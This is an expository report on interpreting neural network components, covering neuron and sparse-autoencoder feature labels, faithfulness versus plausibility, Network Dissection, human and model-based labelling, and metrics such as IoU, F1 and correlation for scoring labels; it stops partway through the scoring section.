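# Approximate interpretation of neural networks: matching internal components to human-readable properties

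## What it means to summarise part of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task, such as continuing a text or sorting photographs. People therefore decide how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Interpretability researchers try to find out what networks have learned, and they often describe one part of a network in a few words, for instance by saying that a certain neuron responds to legal text. Such a description is an approximate interpretation. It leaves out some of what the neuron does, but it can replace a long calculation because the property it names and the result of the calculation vary together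 across many inputs.

### From an input to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

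$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part moves information between token positions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron. More generally, an activation is any number or vector that some part of the network produces on a given input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls activations opaque to a human reader because they are "lists of raw numbers".

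A component is any part of a network that yields one number per input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call this a "unit" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and allow any scalar function of the network's input. A neuron is a component, and so is a direction in activation space, because projecting the activations $h(x)$ onto a fixed vector $\phi$ gives a single number, $\phi^\top h(x)$, for every input $x$. One input can be defined as a whole text, a single token read in its context, or one pixel of an image.

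Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things a person would consider unrelated, so they are less natural components to describe than they first appear. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This can work when features are rare. For example, two features can share one dimension if one pushes the value up and the other pushes it down. If they seldom occur together, a nonlinear decoder that treats positive and negative values separately can recover both. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that, for two features in one dimension, the share of variance this kind of decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. Whether superposition causes polysemantic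 neurons in large language models is still unsettled, since such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the packing. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$, and training minimises

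$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes large entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. If the original vector has 4,000 entries and $z$ is eight times as long, the SAE learns 32,000 directions, of which only a few are active on any one input. Each direction is an SAE feature, and it counts as a component because it gives one number per input.

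This objective does not reward directions for being understandable to people. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if every direction were gibberish, and that the names come afterwards, when a person or a model looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and guesses what they share. These names are the summaries, which the SAE itself does not produce.

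### Properties and summaries

The other half of the match is a property, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". It is a function $p(x)$ that gives, for each input, the probability that the feature in question is present. Oikarinen and colleagues describe several ways to obtain it. With human raters, $p(x)$ can be the share of them who agree that the property holds of $x$; it can also come from a dataset's existing labels or from another model's judgement. (Much of the literature calls properties "features" as well, which invites confusion with SAE features.)

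A summary is then the claim that a component's activation $a(x)$ approximates a property, up to a choice of scale:

$$a(x) \approx \alpha + \beta\,p(x).$$

When $\beta$ is positive, the component is high where the property is present and low where it is absent. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example in which a network is given six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and one neuron is active only on the first three. The property "pet" has the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and fits perfectly. "Dog" fails to predict the neuron's activity on the cat, and "animal" wrongly predicts activity on the last three pictures.

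### Why settle for an approximation

A rough account of a neural network can be worth having even when an exact one is available. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a medical network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. The network's classification of an image can be deduced from a list of every weight, the numbers that encode the image, the order of operations, and the rule that the output is the most probable class. This deduction satisfies one of the standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation, but no radiologist could follow it, and neither could the engineer who built the network.

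Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the problem is a lack of understanding. They describe interpretation as turning an explanation that people cannot follow into one that they can. Some philosophers would object that a list nobody can follow was never an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding depends on the reader, so it is a poor test of whether something explains. For labelling neurons, it makes little difference who is right, because both sides want the readable version.

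One way to summarise a network is to replace its function $f(x)$ with a simpler function $g(x)$ whose outputs are close, for example in squared difference. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, can imitate a network to any accuracy, but the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Pruning makes them readable but less accurate. A neuron label is an extreme case of trading accuracy for readability, since it describes a component in a handful of words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that an approximation by definition loses information, so the readable version and the network will disagree on some inputs. A single counterexample to a label is therefore weak evidence against it. How often counterexamples occur, and on which inputs, matters much more.

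People have written such labels systematically for about a decade, and by hand for longer. In 2015 researchers were already picking out single neurons that tracked quotation marks or line length. In 2017 Network Dissection matched neurons in vision networks against a large set of labelled images. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had one language model write labels for the neurons of another, GPT-2. Others soon did the same for SAE features, which researchers were extracting from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which turn a whole activation vector into a few short passages of English and then try to rebuild the vector from those passages alone. The summaries have become longer and easier to produce, and they now describe entire internal states as well as single neurons.

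### Three claims in one sentence

Somebody who says "this neuron is about dogs" may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is descriptive, that the neuron's activation varies with the presence of dogs on these test inputs. This is a fact about a finite table of numbers, so anyone with the table can check it.

A predictive claim is a claim that the pattern will hold on inputs nobody has tried. The six pictures above cannot show whether it will, because "pet" and "dog or cat" fit them equally well but lead to different predictions for a hamster. Šekrst and Geld note that in 2023 the OpenAI researchers raised the general problem about their own labels, which is that a test of how well a label predicts activations cannot distinguish what the neuron responds to from something that only tends to accompany it. A label that describes the accompanying thing may fail when the data change.

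The causal claim is that the network uses the neuron to process dogs, so changing the neuron's activation would change how the network responds to them. Neither of the weaker claims implies this. Shi and colleagues write that a feature that words describe well "need not be used by the network".

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request, to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. Suppose the activations at some layer predict well whether the model will refuse. Refusal can then be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, then intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested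 conditions. This still does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect survives a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the refusal). Stronger evidence still is needed to say what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it complied.

Joshi and colleagues sort questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Descriptive and predictive claims are both on the lowest rung, association. Automatically written neuron labels are also on this rung, even those that do well on text held back for testing, because they distinguish contexts in which the neuron is active from those in which it is not, without establishing its causal role.

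Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues define it only as a subspace, and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. A reader told that "the model has a feature for deception" needs to know which definition the writer is using, because under the first the writer is already making a causal claim.

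### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge an interpretation by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. For a summary of a component, faithfulness is how well the summary agrees with what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg criticised many authors for conflating the two terms, which were already in use, and called for evaluating faithfulness separately. An interpretation can be convincing without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but in fact highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though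 the highlights have no connection to the model's computation.

Asking people whether an interpretation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. An unfaithful interpretation is most dangerous when someone acts on it, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. This worry has grown as such accounts have become more fluent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

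A description can get a good numerical score even when most of its claims are false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the system rebuilt activations from descriptions in which under 1% of the claims were true of the text, and this accounted for 68% of the variance. Ordinary descriptions, in which under 10% of the claims were true, accounted for 70%.

Jacovi and Goldberg also urged researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. No approximation is faithful everywhere, so any of them can be called unfaithful, and the label is not very informative. They wanted researchers to report how faithful an interpretation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This requires specifying what the interpretation is supposed to get right.

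### A summary's risk

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to say it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper treats every interpretation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone asks a chosen set of questions. Whoever offers the surrogate has to fix three things:

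- a distribution $\mu$ over questions $q$ about the network,
- a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates,
- a measure $D$ of how far a surrogate's answer is from the true one.

Write $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the answer that the network itself gives, $\mathfrak{C}$ being the network together with the distribution of inputs under study, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer one gets from the surrogate $e$. The risk of $e$ is its expected error over the questions:

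$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

For the pet neuron, let each question be "is the neuron active on this picture?", with the six pictures equally likely. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a list of short labels, and let $D$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a label is then the share of pictures for which it gives the wrong answer. Now add a seventh picture, of a hamster, and suppose the neuron is inactive on it.

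| Label | Risk on six pictures | Risk with the hamster |
|---|---|---|
| dog or cat | 0 | 0 |
| pet | 0 | 1/7 |
| dog | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| cat | 2/6 | 2/7 |
| animal | 3/6 | 4/7 |

One more question breaks the tie at the top and puts "pet" level with "dog". In statistical terms, the six pictures did not identify the label, because more than one member of $\mathcal{E}$ reached the lowest risk.

Real activations vary by degree, so squared error is a more natural $D$. With the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the risk of a label is $\mathrm{Var}(a)\,(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between activation and property. For this one kind of question, a high correlation is therefore equivalent to a low risk.

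The three claims differ in $\mu$. A descriptive claim needs only questions about the inputs at hand, while a predictive one needs questions about fresh inputs. For a causal claim, $\mu$ must include questions about interventions, such as "if someone sets this neuron to zero, does the network become less likely to answer 'dog' for this dog?" The label "pet" alone doesn't determine the answer, so the surrogate needs an extra rule, such as always answering yes to intervention questions. Suppose the network doesn't use the neuron. If $\mu$ puts half its weight on the six original questions and half on interventions, the surrogate gets all the original questions right and all the intervention questions wrong. Its risk rises from 0 to 1/2, even though the neuron and the pictures haven't changed.

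Researchers can't ask every question in practice, so they estimate the risk from a sample and should report the sampling error. The residual risk, which is the lowest risk that any member of $\mathcal{E}$ achieves, shows how much of the error is due to the class of labels. For example, if a neuron responds to both pets and legal text, every single-phrase label will do badly. Allowing longer labels ("pets, or legal text, or ...") can lower the risk, but it sacrifices the readability that was the reason for writing a label. People can hold only a handful of interacting parts in mind, which limits how rich $\mathcal{E}$ can usefully be.

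One objection is that a researcher can choose $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ so that a favoured label comes out best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes this and asks researchers to state their choice, so that readers can see, for example, that a label was better only than the alternatives on a short, hand-picked list. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm, which interpretability should find regardless of the questions anyone cares about. The paper's reply seems right as far as it goes: a researcher looking for the one true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the others, and the questions used to gather that evidence affect which algorithms it can rule out.

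## Choosing the component, the property and the test inputs

To measure how well a label fits, a researcher first has to choose a component to describe, properties to test against it, and inputs on which to compare them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made all three choices explicitly in *Network Dissection*, and their procedure is still a good model.

### Network Dissection, step by step

Bau and colleagues labelled the neurons of image-recognition networks. In these networks a neuron (strictly, a channel) looks at every region of the picture, so it produces a grid of activations, its activation map. The properties came from Broden, a collection of images in which people had already named and outlined objects, parts, materials and so on, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure for a neuron $k$ is:

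1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the area where it reaches $T_k$.
4. Compare the marked area with the labelled area for each of 1,197 properties, using intersection over union (the overlap as a share of the two areas combined).
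5. Keep the property with the highest score, and call the neuron a detector for it if the score is above 0.04.

The threshold in step 2 limits what step 5 can find. If the marked area is 0.5% of the total and a property covers 12.5% of the total, the score cannot exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if every marked pixel has the property. Very common properties are therefore unlikely to get the highest score.

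Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and tested only neurons for which raters had accepted a human-written label. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that matter there.

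The search starts with a neuron and looks for the property that best fits it. Someone looking for "the dog neuron" instead starts with a property and looks for the neuron that best fits it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two searches can disagree. For example, the neuron that best fits "dog" may respond to all pets, so that its own best label is "pet".

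### Neurons, directions or SAE features

In an example from Barez and colleagues, an easily interpreted neuron would have a large activation whenever the current word is "blue" and an activation close to zero otherwise. Changing that activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. If neurons were generally like this, researchers would have little reason to study other components, because neurons require no further training and are the same for everyone studying a given network.

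Evidence from AlexNet also suggests that individual neurons can match properties better than arbitrary directions do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it and give the same answers as before. But the number of distinct properties with a detector fell by 80%.

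A researcher interested in a particular property can look for a direction that tracks it, even if no single neuron does. But there are infinitely many directions, so finding one that fits is less impressive than finding a neuron that does.

The main problem with neurons is polysemanticity. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles. Even if the neuron is active on every text that mentions a quantity, the label "quantities" may not describe most of the texts that activate it.

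A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose a neuron is fully active on any of $n$ rare, equally common, non-overlapping things and silent otherwise. The correlation between its activation and a label that names just one of them is then about

$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.71 for two things and 0.5 for four. The label is accurate as far as it goes, but it explains only $1/n$ of the variance. The obvious remedy is to write several labels. PRISM does this for language models, and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) does it for image models, dropping any candidates that are too similar to one another. One neuron in an image classifier then gets separate labels for polka dots and for metal textures. A list of labels doesn't explain why these things belong together, if they do.

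SAE features are supposed to avoid the problem by separating the mixture first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 randomly chosen SAE features with 100 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. The features were on average significantly more interpretable, and their activations were more specific to the described property.

Random choice may flatter the SAE, however, because it gives every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's dominance, the share of the total activation that it contributes on an input:

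$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

In a test of hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. The most dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more often near-duplicates of other features. Making an SAE sparser doesn't seem to help, since sparser SAEs tended to have more dominant features.

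SAE features still look like the better choice for anyone who can train or download an SAE. But it would be sensible to label the dominant features first and report their scores separately, because they account for a disproportionate part of what the SAE represents.

### Who decides whether the property is present

In an annotated dataset such as Broden, the labelling is already done, so testing another neuron takes only computing time. But the set of labels is fixed, so a neuron that responds to something nobody labelled gets a poor score or a misleading label. For example, Bau and colleagues' method labelled one neuron a "crosswalk" detector where a person had written "horizontal lines".

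Medical records are another source of ready-made labels. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) used the diagnostic codes in emergency-department records to study TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. It compared every neuron with every code that occurred at least 100 times, and found that under 1% of neurons were both significantly associated with particular codes and selective for them. The other neurons may still be interpretable, because they may respond to combinations of codes, to rare conditions, or to something that isn't a diagnosis, such as age.

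Crowd workers can judge any property that can be described in a phrase, but they make many mistakes, which are especially harmful when the property is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimated that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. If 10 out of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with this error rate will correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 228 of the others, so nearly all the marked images will have no lizard.

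Asking three people and taking a majority vote helps less than one might expect. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that the property is present, $\eta$ is the error rate, and $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{present}\mid k) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, two yes votes out of three raise the probability to only 15%, and three out of three raise it to 66%. *Beyond Top Activations* uses these probabilities as labels instead of the majority vote. One version uses the same $\pi$ for all images, and another takes it from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches a picture.

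The other saving comes from choosing which images to show. A random sample will contain few lizards or none, so the study draws images more often when the neuron's activation and SigLIP's prediction suggest that they will affect the correlation. It gives these images less weight to correct for the oversampling. Together the two methods cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

The main experiment evaluated the labels that five automatic methods gave to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Three raters judged 180 images for each neuron-label pair, which cost $2.16 per pair at $0.004 per judgement. Having three people label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per pair. A validation test suggests that the resulting correlations are off by about 20% on average, so a true correlation of 0.20 would typically come out as 0.16 or 0.24. In the same test, the average error without SigLIP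 was about 25%.

The scores were low. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.21 across the two networks. Without SigLIP's prior, its average fell to about 0.11, and its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant. A SigLIP model had also chosen the labels for Linear Explanations, so part of its advantage may come from using related models to choose and score the labels. I trust the finding that all the labels were poor more than the exact ranking.

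SigLIP can also do the job alone. Its error was only about 15% higher than the human study's, and it costs almost nothing per label. SigLIP alone is the better choice when the budget allows fewer than about 100 human judgements per label, while human raters do better without it when the budget allows more than about 1,000. These figures come from photographs of familiar objects, which suit SigLIP well. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, add that the model that scores a label should differ from the one that wrote it, because a single model could misunderstand a word the same way both times and give its own label a high score.

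Specialist properties may need expert raters. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of SAE features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers. This is much better than the crowdsourced scores, but the test was much easier because the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores and half of the 30 passages were positive examples.

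The last option is to generate inputs from prompts. If an image generator receives the prompt "a dog", the prompt serves as the label and nobody has to label the image by hand. But the prompt doesn't list everything else in the image, and the other images in the test have no reliable "dog" label. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests of this kind favour labels that are too specific. If a neuron responds to all pets, generated dogs will always confirm the label "dog", and the test won't show that the neuron also responds to cats.

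### Which inputs to test on

Inputs used to write a label should not also be used to score it. With thousands of candidate properties, some will fit a given set of inputs partly by luck, and the search will tend to pick those. Scoring on fresh inputs removes this bias. Oikarinen and Weng, for example, use 70% of their images to find a description, 10% to adjust settings and 20% to score the result. The human experiment in *Beyond Top Activations* was less strict, because most methods could write their labels from the same images that raters later used to judge those labels. If this overlap had any effect, it probably inflated the low scores.

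Many methods write a label from only the handful of inputs on which a component is most active. These are easy to collect and often have something obvious in common, but they may say little about the component's usual work. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording the change in accuracy and loss on each image. They averaged the two changes, with signs chosen so that a helpful neuron has a positive impact $I_k(x)$. The share of a neuron's total impact that falls on the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activation is

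$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I_k(x)|}.$$

| Most active images included | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

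The top 100 images have, on average, about seven times the impact of a typical image, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. The formula adds up absolute changes, so many tiny effects in opposite directions can count for a lot. Even so, a description based on 15 images leaves out nearly all of the impact.

Looking only at the images that activate a component most can also give a wrong account of what it responds to. Neuron 136 in the network's last block is most active on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds mainly to dogs, which the top images don't show. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the most interpretable SAE features stayed predictable from their strongest activations down to their weakest, while accuracy on the others dropped more sharply.

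Oikarinen and Weng's alternative, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of properties,

$$a(x) \approx w_1p_1(x) + w_2p_2(x) + \dots + w_up_u(x),$$

such as "3 × snow + 1 × dog". The method first fits a regression that pushes most weights to zero, using all the training images and not just the most active ones. It then adds properties one at a time from the strongest candidates, and stops at ten or when another would barely improve the fit. On fresh images, the predicted and actual activations in ResNet-50's last block had an average correlation of 0.38, about twice that of the best earlier method tested. These descriptions used between four and five properties on average. With only one property allowed, the correlation was 0.24, so much of the gain comes from accepting a longer description.

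Sampling inputs at random has the opposite weakness, because it can miss the inputs that activate a rare feature. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set of ordinary size would probably contain neither, so the label would go untested. Test sets therefore need extra inputs that activate the feature, although adding them biases some scores unless the scores are corrected.

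None of these precautions helps if all the inputs come from one narrow source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 numbers that represent a whole sentence in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events, and each began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

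Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets, but the patterns changed with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases, unlike in AlexNet. However, the tests differ, and it is easier to find any pattern in ten sentences than to find a match on a fixed list of labelled properties.

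Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

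Some directions did keep a consistent relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than expected by chance, so BERT does have some directions with a general meaning. Holding back part of the Quora questions for testing would not have identified these directions, because the held-back questions would also have shown the song pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and these should include the kind of text the label is meant to be used on.

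## Scoring how well a property matches a component

After recording the activations and labelling the inputs, a researcher has two columns of numbers, $a(x)$ and $p(x)$, and wants a single number for how well they agree. There are many ways to calculate this number, and they can rank the same two properties differently.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The pet neuron is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, and inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of inputs activating the component that have the property, and precision is the share of inputs with the property that activate the component. Oikarinen and colleagues calculate both for four labels, along with intersection over union (IoU), the score from Network Dissection. Here, IoU is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and have the property, divided by the number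 that do at least one of these.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so "animal" has perfect recall, and recall alone cannot distinguish it from "pet". The neuron is active on every dog and every cat, so "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision, although each misses part of what the neuron responds to. Of the three measures, "pet" scores higher than every other property only on IoU.

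The same thing happens with text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an SAE feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall.

Most human studies nevertheless measure recall, because people then only have to judge whether a label fits the images that activate the component most. Raters did roughly this when they checked Bau and colleagues' labels on 15 images. Such a study cannot show that a label is too broad, because it leaves out inputs that have the property but don't activate the component.

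Some papers swap the terms "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the component's activity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, treats the SAE feature as a classifier for the property, so its "precision" is recall in this report. The safest way to tell the two apart is to check the denominator, which for recall, as defined here, is the number of active inputs.

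### A worked example

Suppose a component is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages of text, and somebody proposes the label "contracts". There are 2,000 passages about contracts, and the component is active on 800 of them.

| | About contracts | Not about contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | $n_{11}$ = 800 | $n_{10}$ = 200 | 1,000 |
| Inactive | $n_{01}$ = 1,200 | $n_{00}$ = 97,800 | 99,000 |
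| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall and precision are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}} = \frac{800}{1{,}000} = 0.80, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}} = \frac{800}{2{,}000} = 0.40.$$

The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{1{,}600}{3{,}000} = 0.53, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{800}{2{,}200} = 0.36.$$

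F1 can be computed from IoU as $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so the two scores contain the same information and always rank labels in the same order. F1 is larger than IoU unless both are 0 or both are 1.

Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the component and the property agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{n} = \frac{98{,}600}{100{,}000} = 0.986.$$

This high accuracy comes almost entirely from the 97,800 passages that are not about contracts and do not activate the component. When a component is rarely active, accuracy mostly measures that rarity. A label that never applied would score higher, at 0.990, and a property present on 2,000 passages but unrelated to the component would still score about 0.970.

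Pearson correlation corrects for this by comparing each column with its own mean:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}.$$

With only zeros and ones in both columns, it becomes

$$r = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{1{,}000\times 99{,}000\times 2{,}000\times 98{,}000}} = 0.56.$$

The squared correlation is 0.31, so the label explains about 31% of the variance in the component's activity. An unrelated property would have a correlation of about zero. If the component and the property are both rare, $r$ is close to $\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}$, which is 0.57 here. Readers can use this approximation to check a published score quickly.

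The base rates also limit the maximum correlation. Even if all 1,000 active passages had been about contracts, $r$ would have been 0.70, because the property is twice as common as the activity. A moderate correlation may therefore mean that the label has the right subject but is too broad.

### Activations that vary by degree

Real activations are rarely just on or off. Pearson correlation can use their actual values, but F1 and IoU need a threshold above which the component counts as active. The choice of threshold can change the score a great deal, so a published F1 or IoU means little without it. Suppose the component in the example is weakly active on another 1,000 passages, 700 of which are about contracts. If a lower threshold includes them, recall and precision both become 0.75, and IoU goes from 0.36 to 0.60.

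However, a few huge activations can dominate a correlation computed over the full range. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the activations of SAE features in GPT-2 without the marker that normally opens a text. The activation vector at the first real token was then 29 times as long as the median, and that token received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with the stored ones, and adding the marker raised it to 0.98. Checking the largest activations is therefore worthwhile before trusting any correlation.

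Scores also depend on whether one input is a token or a passage. If a component is active on one token in 1,000, and these tokens are scattered at random, about 12% of 128-token passages will contain at least one of them. Because the base rates differ, scores calculated by token and by passage should not appear in the same ranking.

Two other common scores use the degrees in the property column. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher $p(x)$ than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) comes from lowering a threshold on $p(x)$ step by step and calculating recall $R_j$ and precision $P_j$ each time:

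$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j.$$

The AUC and AUPRC both reach 1 when every active input has a higher $p(x)$ than every inactive one. For an uninformative label, the AUC is 0.5, but the AUPRC is about the share of inputs on which the component is active, here 0.01.

Comparing "contracts" with the broader label "legal text" shows how the scores differ. Suppose 10,000 passages are legal, including all 1,000 that activate the component. Balanced accuracy, also in the table, is the average of recall and the share of inactive inputs that lack the property. It equals the AUC when $p(x)$ takes only the values 0 and 1.

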